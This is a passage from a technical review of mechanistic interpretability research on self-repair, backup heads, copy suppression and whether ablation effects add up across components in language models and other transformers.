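They describe these effects as approximately linear, but their line compares the direct effect lost on each prompt with the size of the response on that prompt. The self-repair function would also produce a perfect line across prompts because it adds u whenever x is missing, even though it switches on abruptly. To find a threshold, a researcher has to vary the dose on the same prompt.

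### Erasure and copy suppression

Erasure is the simplest way for a network to compensate without a dedicated repair mechanism. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a logit, and a later component that depends on it adds −0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Deleting the early component also ends the erasure, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the self-repair is 0.7x even though no component has taken over the deleted one's function.

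Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure* and traced it to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and, for each token, found the neuron in that layer whose contribution to the correct token's logit rose the most. In most cases, that neuron had been lowering the logit and lowered it less after the ablation. Picking the largest rise favours neurons that started low, so it may exaggerate the pattern.

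A few neurons often did much of the repair. Each layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet on more than 40% of the tokens where one head mattered most, the strongest neuron restored at least 10% of that head's direct effect. Different prompts involved different neurons. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out a similar mechanism in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. It operates in three steps:

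1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights fit this description. For 96% of the vocabulary, predicting a token makes the head attend most strongly to that same token. For 85%, the attended token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text.

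On the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary" and head 10.7, a negative name mover, suppresses that prediction. When the name movers are ablated, head 10.7 has much less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's direct contribution before and after this ablation and found that the two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the total self-repair by later heads.

By contrast, the backup name movers attend more to "Mary" and copy it when the name movers are ablated. The name movers' output therefore suppresses the backups in the intact network, and the ablation removes that suppression. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direction that represents the prediction of "Mary" from the change in the backups' input, most backups responded about as strongly as before. Some other part of the name movers' output must therefore be mainly responsible for the suppression.

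A component can be part of such a standing arrangement and still look unimportant in the intact network. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of removing each one from intact GPT-2 small, the ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads only a little better than chance (ROC-AUC 0.60). This ranking reflects b₀, the backup's starting contribution, and not g, the steepness of its response. The ranking described earlier, by how closely each head's activity varied with that of the name movers, did much better in the same intact network, as one would expect if the connection is always active.

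### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish a gradual response from a switch. They asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) whether short factual statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. For each model, the researchers kept the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. They calculated the margin as the average logit of words such as "true" minus that of words such as "false", and reversed the sign for false statements.

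In each model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the *core*, accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activation with its activation on the opposite statement removed 53 to 57% of the margin.

They then placed every possible intervention on a core neuron on a single scale. Let a be the neuron's activation on a statement, a′ its activation on the opposite statement, m the midpoint between the two, and Δ = a′ − a. A dose λ sets the neuron to

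m − (λ/2)Δ.

At λ = +1 the neuron has its normal activation. At λ = 0 its activation is at the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes true from false. At λ = −1 it has the activation of the opposite statement, which inverts the signal, and values below −1 exaggerate the inversion.

On this scale, standard ablations give uncontrolled doses. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, so the midpoint is 4. Replacing the activation with an average of 4 gives a dose of 0. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, well past inversion, and +2 on the false one, where it strengthens the signal it should remove. Mean ablation can also miss a dose of 0 on individual pairs. When a pair's two activations are close together, even a small distance between the mean and the midpoint is a large dose, and in this data the dose reached 5.1. Resampling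 within the task leaves the signal alone or inverts it with roughly equal probability.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that such variation in dose, not noise, makes the measured response vary between random replacements. This might explain some of the irregularity that Rushing and Nanda found between tokens, but Ahmad and colleagues did not test it on ordinary text.

To measure how a later component responds, they used a *nested intervention*:

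1. Set the core to a chosen dose and record the margin.
2. Keep the core at that dose, and give the later component the activation it has on the opposite statement when the core receives the same dose there.
3. Subtract the second margin from the first. The difference, E(λ), is the later component's contribution at that dose.

The core has the same dose in both runs, so its own effect on the margin cancels. The contribution includes all of the later component's effects through other components, which a direct effect excludes.

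### The affine law

Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions roughly follow a straight line between λ = +1 and λ = −1:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here *own* is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ measures how strongly the component depends on the core. A component with a positive slope is a relay, since its contribution falls as the signal weakens. A component with a negative slope contributes more as the signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call all such components counterweights, but by the algebra above, a negative slope fits a linear backup equally well.

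The table shows one neuron with a negative slope from each model. Each value is the sum of the neuron's contributions, in logits, on the true and the false statement. The middle column comes from the fitted lines.

| Neuron | Normal signal (λ = +1) | No signal (λ = 0) | Inverted signal (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 23, no. 8972 | −0.10 | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| Gemma, layer 38, no. 7088 | −2.14 | −0.44 | +1.09 |
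| Qwen, layer 27, no. 13033 | −5.74 | −3.58 | −1.01 |
| Mistral, layer 31, no. 8773 | −1.52 | −0.79 | +0.07 |

All four are also counterweights in the narrow sense, because they oppose the right verdict in the intact model. They still oppose it when the core's signal is removed, but less strongly. When the signal is inverted, three of them begin to support the right verdict, and the Qwen neuron does so at a larger dose. This change does not mean that they have taken over the core's role, since any component that pushes against the core supports the right verdict when the core favours the wrong one.

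Of the 81 components that could receive the core's output, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. Seven of the other 13 had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the cutoff. Most of the components therefore respond to the core, but we cannot tell the shape of the response from these counts, since a component that switched on halfway would also have a nonzero slope.

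After fitting the lines to doses of +1, 0 and −1, Ahmad and colleagues ran two more, +½ and −½, which provide the evidence about shape. The lines explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance at the new doses, and the median error was 9% of a component's range. A component that switched on abruptly anywhere between +1 and −1 would have missed its line by at least 40% of its range at one of the half doses, so abrupt switches cannot have been common in these averages.

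The straight line is only an approximation. A quadratic curve through the same three doses predicted the half doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error, so the responses bend measurably. Allowing for this small bend changed the estimated slopes by less than 3%. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their test shows the response is smooth but does not show that it is linear.

This test doesn't rule out a late-starting response. Only one dose, +½, lies between the normal signal and no signal, so the experiment could miss a short flat stretch near the intact state. Averaging the measurements over hundreds of pairs could also blur thresholds that differ from pair to pair.

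One strong response does look like a flat stretch followed by a rise. Neuron 13669 in layer 31 of Mistral opposed the right verdict by 4.0 logits at λ = +1 and still by 3.1 at −1, but supported it by 0.4 at −3. Its contribution changed nearly four times as much over the second interval as over the first. Its fitted line predicted the half doses no better than a constant. No natural input produces a dose of −3, so the steep part may be a reaction to an extreme activation. Most other responses level off beyond −1, and Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only up to that point.

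### How far the dose result reaches

The weights partly predicted how strongly a component responded. Without running the model, Ahmad and colleagues measured how well the direction in which the core writes matches the directions that each later component reads. This alignment had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the slope, which is good evidence that the connection exists before any ablation. But the alignment does not predict the slope's sign, and it correlates about as well with the component's contribution in the intact model, so it is not specific to compensation.

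Changes in normalisation cannot explain the result. Rescaling the residual stream multiplies a contribution by a positive number, so it cannot turn opposition into support. In three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues examined closely, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen, normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response. Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30% is compatible with this because the interventions differ. Deleting a component usually reduces the residual stream's norm, while swapping in an opposite signal often does not. Ahmad and colleagues recommend holding the normalisation factor fixed in deletion experiments.

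The choice of components is a larger limitation. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 negative slopes to 16 positive ones describes this selection, not the whole models. The selection would have excluded any backup whose output does not correspond to such words. The study also covers only one task, with the answer read from a single token. In the appendix, Ahmad and colleagues concede that a component could have almost no connection to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. They call this "genuine gating" and write that nothing in their results rules it out.

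### The IOI heads on the same scale

Ahmad and colleagues also tested a circuit that others had mapped, dosing name-mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small. Instead of true and false statements, they used paired prompts with the two names swapped. Ten heads from the published circuit and related work are in later layers, where they can respond. Seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes.

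Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.886, about seven times that of the next steepest, head 11.2. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 had negligible slopes. For 10.1, this agrees with the earlier finding that it contributes about the same with or without the name movers.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup reported in this circuit is the release of a connection already active in the intact model. The slopes support this for the seven heads, but the label "counterweight" does not fit all of them. In measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, heads 10.2 and 10.10 support the right name in the intact model. Because their slopes are negative, they are linear backups. Head 11.2 starts by opposing the right name and ends by supporting it, so it is a counterweight only at the start of the line.

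The remaining head, 11.10, is the second negative name mover, and its response first fell and then rose. It depends on both the name movers and 10.7. McDougall and colleagues had already found that 10.7 affects 11.10, because once 10.7 has suppressed a token, 11.10 has less left to suppress. Ahmad and colleagues therefore dosed 10.7 together with the name movers. A straight line then explained 97% of the variation in 11.10's response, up from 41%. A third component that is itself responding can therefore produce a curved response that might suggest a threshold.

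The same caution applies to head 11.2. In the experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, it responded strongly to the loss of all three name movers but hardly at all to the loss of 9.9 alone. This could reflect a threshold in the number of missing heads, or name mover 10.0, which lies between 9.9 and 11.2, may have made up for the loss of 9.9 before the signal reached 11.2. A researcher can test this second explanation by holding 10.0 at its intact output while removing 9.9.

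### Dosing two core neurons together

Gemma, Qwen and Mistral each have two core neurons, so Ahmad and colleagues could dose them separately and together. They measured the average change in the contributions of components that oppose the verdict in the intact model. This measure differs from the interaction I(A,B), which concerns the margin, but the logic is the same. If the later components respond linearly to each core neuron, and independently of the other, the two separate responses should add up to the joint one.

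Dosing both neurons always moved the later components more than dosing either one alone. Ahmad and colleagues write that at low doses the joint response also exceeded the sum of the two separate responses. This was true of Mistral at λ = −1 and −3, but their figures for Gemma fall below the sum.

| Dose in Gemma | First core neuron alone | Second alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
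| λ = −1 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| λ = −3 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the signal that the untouched core neuron still carries when they dose only one, but that signal cannot fully explain it. If the later components responded linearly and the untouched neuron kept its normal output, the effects of dosing each neuron separately would add up to the effect of dosing both. The later components may respond more steeply when both signals weaken, which would be a mild form of threshold. Alternatively, the core neuron in the later layer may make up for some of the loss when the earlier one is dosed.

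Gemma's shortfall could arise because the response levels off or because the first core neuron passes part of its signal through the second. A freezing test, which doses one core neuron while holding the other at its normal activation, would help tell these explanations apart.

### Did training teach the network to repair itself?

A component can respond to a loss while the network runs even if training did not favour that response as a way to repair damage. The freezing test can establish that the component responds, but no ablation of the finished network can settle why training produced that response.

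Compensation does not require dropout, an early suspected cause, since the Hydra effect appeared in a model trained without it. Dropout may still strengthen the effect, because randomly switching off parts of a network during training favors networks that can do without any one part. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, than in GPT-2. But the Pythia models also use separate matrices for reading and predicting tokens, while GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout.

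McGrath and colleagues were puzzled that a model would devote parameters to surviving damage that never occurs in use. They conjectured that training updates may occasionally break a component, and that this "natural dropout" would favor networks that still work when a component fails. They presented no evidence for this. Testing it would require tracking components through training to see whether backups form after such failures.

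Copy suppression is useful even when nothing is broken, which suggests that the self-repair it produces may not have developed for that purpose. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues speculate that such heads may form to curb overconfidence or to correct earlier heads that copy too readily. On either theory, the head would form because it helps with ordinary prediction, and self-repair would be a side effect.

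Rushing and Nanda reached a similar view after first assuming that self-repair was purposeful. The share of self-repair due to normalisation follows from the mathematics of rescaling, and they warn that other cases may also be accidents of putting a model into a state that doesn't normally occur.

They also discuss a broader explanation, the *iterative inference* hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer tends to reduce the remaining error. An early head that can do a job does it and leaves a signal that the job is done. Without that head, the signal is absent, and a later head with the same ability does the job instead. On this view, compensation needs no mechanism for detecting damage.

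Some of their experiments support the idea. When they added the output of certain heads to those heads' own input, a head in GPT-2 medium contributed less, in proportion to the amount added. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names, which suggests that both groups respond to the same cue.

Other evidence counts against iterative inference as a general account. Some heads contributed more, not less, when they received their own output. Rushing and Nanda also observed informally that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to be repaired. Some circuits rely on specialised steps in a fixed order, and later layers cannot easily repeat those steps. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI task perform one such step.

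Pretraining on text is enough to produce the responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured, without instruction tuning. They repeated the experiment on the base versions of all four models, and the featured components responded in the same direction as in the tuned versions. In Gemma, 11 components opposed the verdict in both versions, and at the largest dose all 11 supported it in both. In the base versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the featured components restored a larger share of the margin that the intervention had destroyed than they did in the tuned versions. In Qwen, for example, they restored 22 to 27% in the base version and 9 to 10% in the tuned one.

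Models can also be robust to damaged input without any practice at repairing it. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers to continue arithmetic sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The training sequences contained no errors, yet the models often gave the right continuation after the researchers deleted or replaced some of the numbers. Accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the positions were corrupted. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, it fell that far only when 90% were corrupted, so practice at repair strengthened an ability the models already had.

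Garg and Beck treat recovery from bad input as related to, but distinct from, self-repair. Their result also fits additive voting. A long arithmetic sequence repeats the same pattern many times, so a model that adds up evidence from many positions can lose some of it and still reach the right answer without any component changing its behaviour.

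## How often do effects add up in other models and tasks?

Nobody has established a reliable rate, because researchers have run joint tests on few models, and each study chose its components, group sizes and measures differently. The published results include additive, superadditive and subadditive effects. Effects are closest to additive for single neurons and small changes to the residual stream. In several models, groups of heads or blocks have done more damage together than the sum of their separate effects, while features of a biology model have had less effect together than that sum. Few of these studies checked whether any component changed its output, so most of the results fit both voting and compensation.

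### Factual recall as a sum of votes

The most explicit claim that a language model adds up votes concerns factual recall. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They call a model's output additive if it meets three conditions:

1. Several components independently and directly raise the logit of the right answer, relative to the average logit.
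2. These components differ in kind, meaning that they favour different sets of tokens.
3. Their contributions add up on the right answer, even if single components would put another token first.

"Summing Up the Facts" found four kinds of contribution. In a prompt about which country the Colosseum is in, subject heads read from "The Colosseum" and raise the scores of facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads read from "country of" and raise the scores of many countries. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers also raise the scores of many countries.

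Suppose the subject heads and the relation heads make the following contributions, and nothing else matters.

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Neither group alone is enough to make "Italy" the top prediction, but their sum is. The logit of "Italy" falls by 2 after either removal and by 4 after both, so the effects on the logit are exactly additive. Accuracy, however, falls from 1 to 0 after either removal and cannot fall further, so its interaction is −1, as for an AND gate.

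Most of the evidence comes from direct logit attribution, which Chughtai and colleagues extended to split a head's contribution by the tokens it attends to. They found that the output of subject heads did not depend on the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, a subject head still raised the logit for "basketball". Patching the strongest relation heads did not lower performance on average, which suggests that their output carries little information about the subject.

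These results show that the contributions coexist in the intact network. Additive voting, as defined here, also requires each contribution to stay the same when another is removed, and direct logit attribution cannot test that. A relation head that ignores the subject might still respond to the loss of a subject head. There is reason for caution because McGrath and colleagues used the same kind of prompt in the Hydra study and found that later layers did respond to ablation. They studied a different model and removed whole layers, so the two findings are compatible. The definition behind these results is stricter than additive voting in other respects, since ten identical heads that never respond to one another would fail its second condition.

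*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) offers similar evidence about neurons. In the paper's task, GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating most of the 3,072 neurons in the layer 10 MLP has almost no effect. None of the ten most important neurons favours exactly the later years, but the sum of their direct contributions, again measured in the intact network, roughly does.

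### Refusal

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, tested additivity by removing pairs of MLP neurons. Their measure for refusal was the average logit of words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus the average logit of words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". For each pair, they calculated

ε = |Δ(AB) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)| / |Δ(AB)|,

which is the size of the interaction as a share of the joint effect. They tested 105 pairs in four models. In Qwen3-4B, among neurons with measurable effects of their own, the average was 0.022, so the joint effect differed from the sum by about 2%. When they removed pairs of the most important neurons, they again found only negligible interactions.

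The close fit probably has two causes. First, neurons in the same MLP layer work in parallel from the same input, so one cannot respond to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, pairs from different layers departed from additivity about four times as much as pairs from the same layer. Second, each neuron moves the residual stream only a short distance, and the interaction between two neurons tends to shrink with the product of their distances. The strongly interacting rows of DNABERT-2 showed that being in the same layer is not enough by itself to make effects add up.

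Liu and colleagues point out that the test cannot rule out interactions in circuits spread over many neurons whose individual effects are too small to distinguish from noise. The test covers only neurons with measurable effects, so it also excludes silent backups. An interaction near zero does not rule out compensation by a third component.

Erramilli studied refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B by pushing the residual stream at eight layers along directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts, without removing any component. To measure the effect, Erramilli compared the log probabilities of four refusal openings with those of four compliant openings. Erramilli then fitted two models to the results at push strengths 0.5 and 1.0, and tested them at 0.75 on 128 new combinations of pushes and 224 new prompts.

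| Model | Parameters | Average error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 20 | 0.003790 | 0.9829 |
| With 28 pair terms | 48 | 0.003801 | 0.9835 |

The pair terms increased the average error by 0.29%. Erramilli treats this result as a reason to stop at the simpler model. The 95% interval ran from a 3.56% increase to a 5.65% reduction, slightly past the 5% reduction that Erramilli had chosen in advance as worthwhile, so Erramilli does not claim that the two models are equivalent.

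The test also covered a narrow range. Given the R² and the root-mean-square error of 0.0047, the responses had a standard deviation of only about 0.036. Any smooth network is almost linear over a small enough range, so near-additivity is unsurprising here. Larger pushes, or deleting whole components, could still reveal interactions.

### Early MLP layers in the greater-than task

The greater-than task also gives a clear superadditive result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the first four MLP layers of GPT-2 small, one at a time and in pairs, on 1,000 prompts. They replaced each output with its average over prompts whose starting year ends in 01, and measured the average logit of the later years minus the average logit of the others. Removing MLP 1 lowered this difference by 0.374, and removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, 24% more than the sum of the separate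 effects.

| MLP layers removed | Interaction |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.286 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.391 |
| 0 and 3 | −0.361 |
| 1 and 2 | +0.216 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.039 |
| 2 and 3 | +0.134 |

Four of the six interactions are negative and two are positive, a split that the average of −0.12 would have hidden. The original study described these layers as a chain in which each MLP relies on the earlier ones, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. Such a chain should produce negative interactions, and the missing link between MLPs 1 and 2 is consistent with their positive one. MLP 3 does rely on MLP 2 in that description, so whatever makes their interaction positive must outweigh the effect of that link.

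Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that MLP 2 partly compensates for MLP 1 and MLP 3. MLP 2 can respond to the loss of MLP 1, but it can't respond to the loss of MLP 3 because it runs first. Any compensation between MLP 2 and MLP 3 must therefore come from MLP 3. Passive duplication could also explain both positive results.

### The heads that support copying

Wang measured copying ability by giving a model 128 random tokens followed by the same tokens again. The model can't predict random tokens the first time, so the fall in loss from the first block to the second shows how well it copies. In GPT-2 small, the copying group described earlier has 30 heads, including all five known induction heads. Replacing their outputs with averages removed 94.7% of the copying ability, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of the same size spread over the same layers. A large drop in copying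 ability recurred in six models, up to Pythia-2.8B, although the matched controls described earlier gave much less clear results in the larger models and in GPT-Neo.

These losses show that the group matters for copying, but a large joint loss doesn't by itself show that the heads interact. Wang describes the 25 heads other than the induction heads as almost inert one at a time and concludes that they hold redundant machinery. Removing all 25 destroyed 72.9% of the ability, but that averages only 2.9% per head, so 25 small independent votes could produce the same total. For the 42 other heads in GPT-2 medium, the average is 1.8%. Comparing the joint loss with the sum of the single-head effects would show whether it was larger than independent votes predict.

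The comparison between the main copying heads and the rest of the group does test an interaction, which was superadditive in GPT-2 medium and subadditive in GPT-2 small. Only the GPT-2 medium result therefore belongs with the superadditive cases, which also include the MambaVision blocks and the name movers and backups of the IOI circuit.

### Features of a single-cell model

The largest set of subadditive results comes from Geneformer, a transformer that reads a cell's genes as tokens. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Kendiukhov set features to zero one, two or three at a time in 200 cells from a laboratory cell line and measured how features in layer 17 changed.

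Seven of the eight triplets contained features from one biological process, such as cell division or metabolism, and the eighth mixed features for DNA repair and cell division. On average, the joint effect was 0.74 of the sum for pairs, 0.59 for triplets from one process and 0.56 for the mixed triplet. Of 5,000 measurements on individual layer-17 features, 4,703 were subadditive, 290 additive and seven superadditive. In an earlier study of 20 pairs, each from a single process, Kendiukhov found the same median ratio of 0.74 and no superadditive pairs.

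Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, with each feature carrying its own copy of the same information, and infers that the model has no gates that need several features at once. But as described earlier, duplicates should produce superadditive damage, and an AND gate, which needs all its inputs, should produce subadditive damage. The data are therefore evidence against backups and duplicates among these features and are compatible with AND gates.

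Shared pathways are another possible cause. If one feature acts through another, or if several feed a unit whose output soon reaches its minimum as they are removed, removing a second feature has less effect. If this explanation is right, the effects of features from different processes should be closer to additive. Those of the mixed triplet were not, although a single triplet is weak evidence.

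Pairwise interactions alone can explain why the ratio is lower for triplets than for pairs. If each feature has an effect of 1, a pair ratio of 0.74 means a joint effect of 1.48 and an interaction of −0.52. With no three-way term, the joint effect of three features would be 3 − 3 × 0.52 = 1.44, a ratio of 0.48. The observed ratio of 0.59 corresponds to a joint effect of 1.77, so the three-way term is about +0.33, and removing three features changes the later ones more than the pairwise interactions alone predict.

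The measure itself may explain much of the shortfall. In the same paper's main tracing experiment, Kendiukhov scores effects with Cohen's d, an average change divided by a standard deviation. Suppose the triplet test used the same score, with the standard deviation taken over the changes in different cells, and each removal had the same average effect, with independent variation of the same size from cell to cell. Removing two features would then double the average change but multiply its standard deviation by √2. The score would rise only by a factor of √2, giving a ratio of √2/2 = 0.71 for two features and, by the same reasoning, √3/3 = 0.58 for three. Perfectly independent votes would therefore produce almost the observed ratios. The match may be a coincidence, since variation between cells need not be independent, but the average changes before division would test additivity better.

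### Pairs of heads and MLP layers

Pairs of a head and an MLP layer have no consistent sign. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) used five pairs of names to search for the components that perform the IOI task in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Three of the five resulting circuits contained both a head and an MLP layer. In each of these, Khemais set one head and one MLP layer to zero, separately and together.

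| Names | Earlier component | Size of the interaction as a share of the single effects | Joint effect compared with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | MLP layer | 12.4% | Larger |
| Alice and Bob | MLP layer | 32.7% | Larger |
| Sarah and Tom | Head | 6.6% | Smaller |

For Sarah and Tom, both removals did damage, and the joint damage was 0.117 logits less than the sum. This would happen if the later MLP layer relayed part of the head's signal. Khemais found no rule that predicts the sign of the interaction from the two single effects. Judging from the derivation, this is because the interaction depends on how the first loss spreads through the layers in between and on how sensitive the later component is to what it receives. Three pairs, each measured on a single example, are weak evidence of how common either sign is.

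Khemais also compared joint damage with the sum of the components' direct effects in five small transformers trained on an artificial task. Over 18 combinations of components from different layers, the median gap was 0.30 logits. The interaction between layers was larger, with a median size of 0.59 logits, because it often opposed the responses that each removal caused by itself. For one pair of heads in neighbouring layers, those single responses had a median total of 3.85 logits, but the gap was only 0.11. The joint damage can therefore match the sum of the direct effects while differing greatly from the sum of the single effects.

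*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) describes a similar test of heads against selected MLP units in medical language models. AlphaMed-8B had a clearly subadditive interaction of −1.806, which is 23.7% of the summed effect and implies a sum of about 7.6 and a joint effect of about 5.8. The interactions in the other models were no larger than 0.36, and the paper does not interpret them because the experiment has not been repeated. Reporting interactions only as shares can mislead when the summed effect is small. AFM-OpenMed had the highest ratio, +0.678, but its interaction was only 0.122 and its summed effect 0.180.

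### How selection and group size affect the sign

Researchers seldom test components at random. They often choose groups that earlier work suggested were related, such as the name movers and their backups. Gong and colleagues found that random sets of heads of the same size in the same model were roughly additive. A collection of published cases will therefore overstate how often arbitrary components interact.

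A search for important components can also work in the opposite direction. Khemais built each circuit by restoring one component after another and keeping whichever helped most. When either of two components is enough, restoring the first recovers the answer, so restoring the second adds nothing and the search leaves it out. The circuit therefore tends to contain few duplicates whose joint removal could do extra damage.

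Group size can reverse the result. For one type of sycophancy, *Gotta Catch them all* reported that ablating six heads together did far less damage than the sum of their individual effects, while ablating ten did close to the sum. For the other two types, the damage rose from at most 24% of the sum with six heads to between 127 and 148% with ten. The four extra heads may have included partners of the first six, but a simpler explanation is that damage was measured by KL divergence, which for small changes grows with the square of the change in the logits. Removing ten identical votes would then do ten times the summed damage without any interaction in the logits.

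Ablating a larger group of neurons can also do less damage than ablating a smaller one without any compensation. Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by how strongly they responded to a changed prompt, ignoring whether they pushed towards or against refusal. Ablating the top 50 had less effect than ablating the top ten because some of the additional neurons pushed the other way. When they accounted for the direction of each neuron's push, the effect grew steadily with the number removed. Adding up signed votes is enough to explain both results.

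### What the comparison supports

The table compares the main cases. Its last column covers only evidence that a change in a component's output made up for a loss.

| Model and task | Intervention | Measure | Interaction | Evidence of a compensating change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, factual recall | Mostly none; contributions in the intact network | Logits | Not tested by those contributions | None |
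| Qwen3-4B, refusal | Pairs of neurons removed | Logits | Close to zero | None |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, refusal | Pushes at eight layers | Log probabilities | No detected gain from pair terms | None |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | Pairs of early MLP layers removed | Logits | Two positive, four negative | None |
| GPT-2 small and medium, copying | Two groups of heads removed | Loss | Negative in small, positive in medium | None |
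| Geneformer | Pairs and triplets of features removed | Changes in later features | Almost all negative | None; later features changed, but they were the outcome |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | A head and an MLP layer removed | Logits | Both signs | None |

The comparison supports treating effects as approximately additive for single neurons and small interventions, but not for whole layers or large groups of heads, where interactions are at least a quarter of the summed effect in several models. The signs of the interactions don't show how common compensation is, because a positive interaction may come from passive duplication, a negative one may come from a relay or an AND gate, and a zero may hide a response by a third component.

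The strongest evidence that components change their outputs still comes from the experiments on IOI, on true and false statements, and on factual prompts in the Hydra study. For most of the cases in the table, it would help to do one more set of runs, removing some components while freezing later ones. In the greater-than task, a researcher could remove MLP 1 while freezing MLP 2, and remove MLP 2 while freezing MLP 3. The runs for copying would remove the five induction heads and freeze the later heads in the group, and those for factual recall would remove the subject heads and freeze the later relation heads.

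In the two DNABERT-2 rows, the paired components share a layer, so the researcher would have to freeze later components instead of one member of the pair. In MambaVision, removing one attention block and freezing the later ones would show how much of the extra damage comes from blocks that respond. Weakening a component gradually in each of these models would show whether any response grows steadily or starts only after most of the signal is gone.
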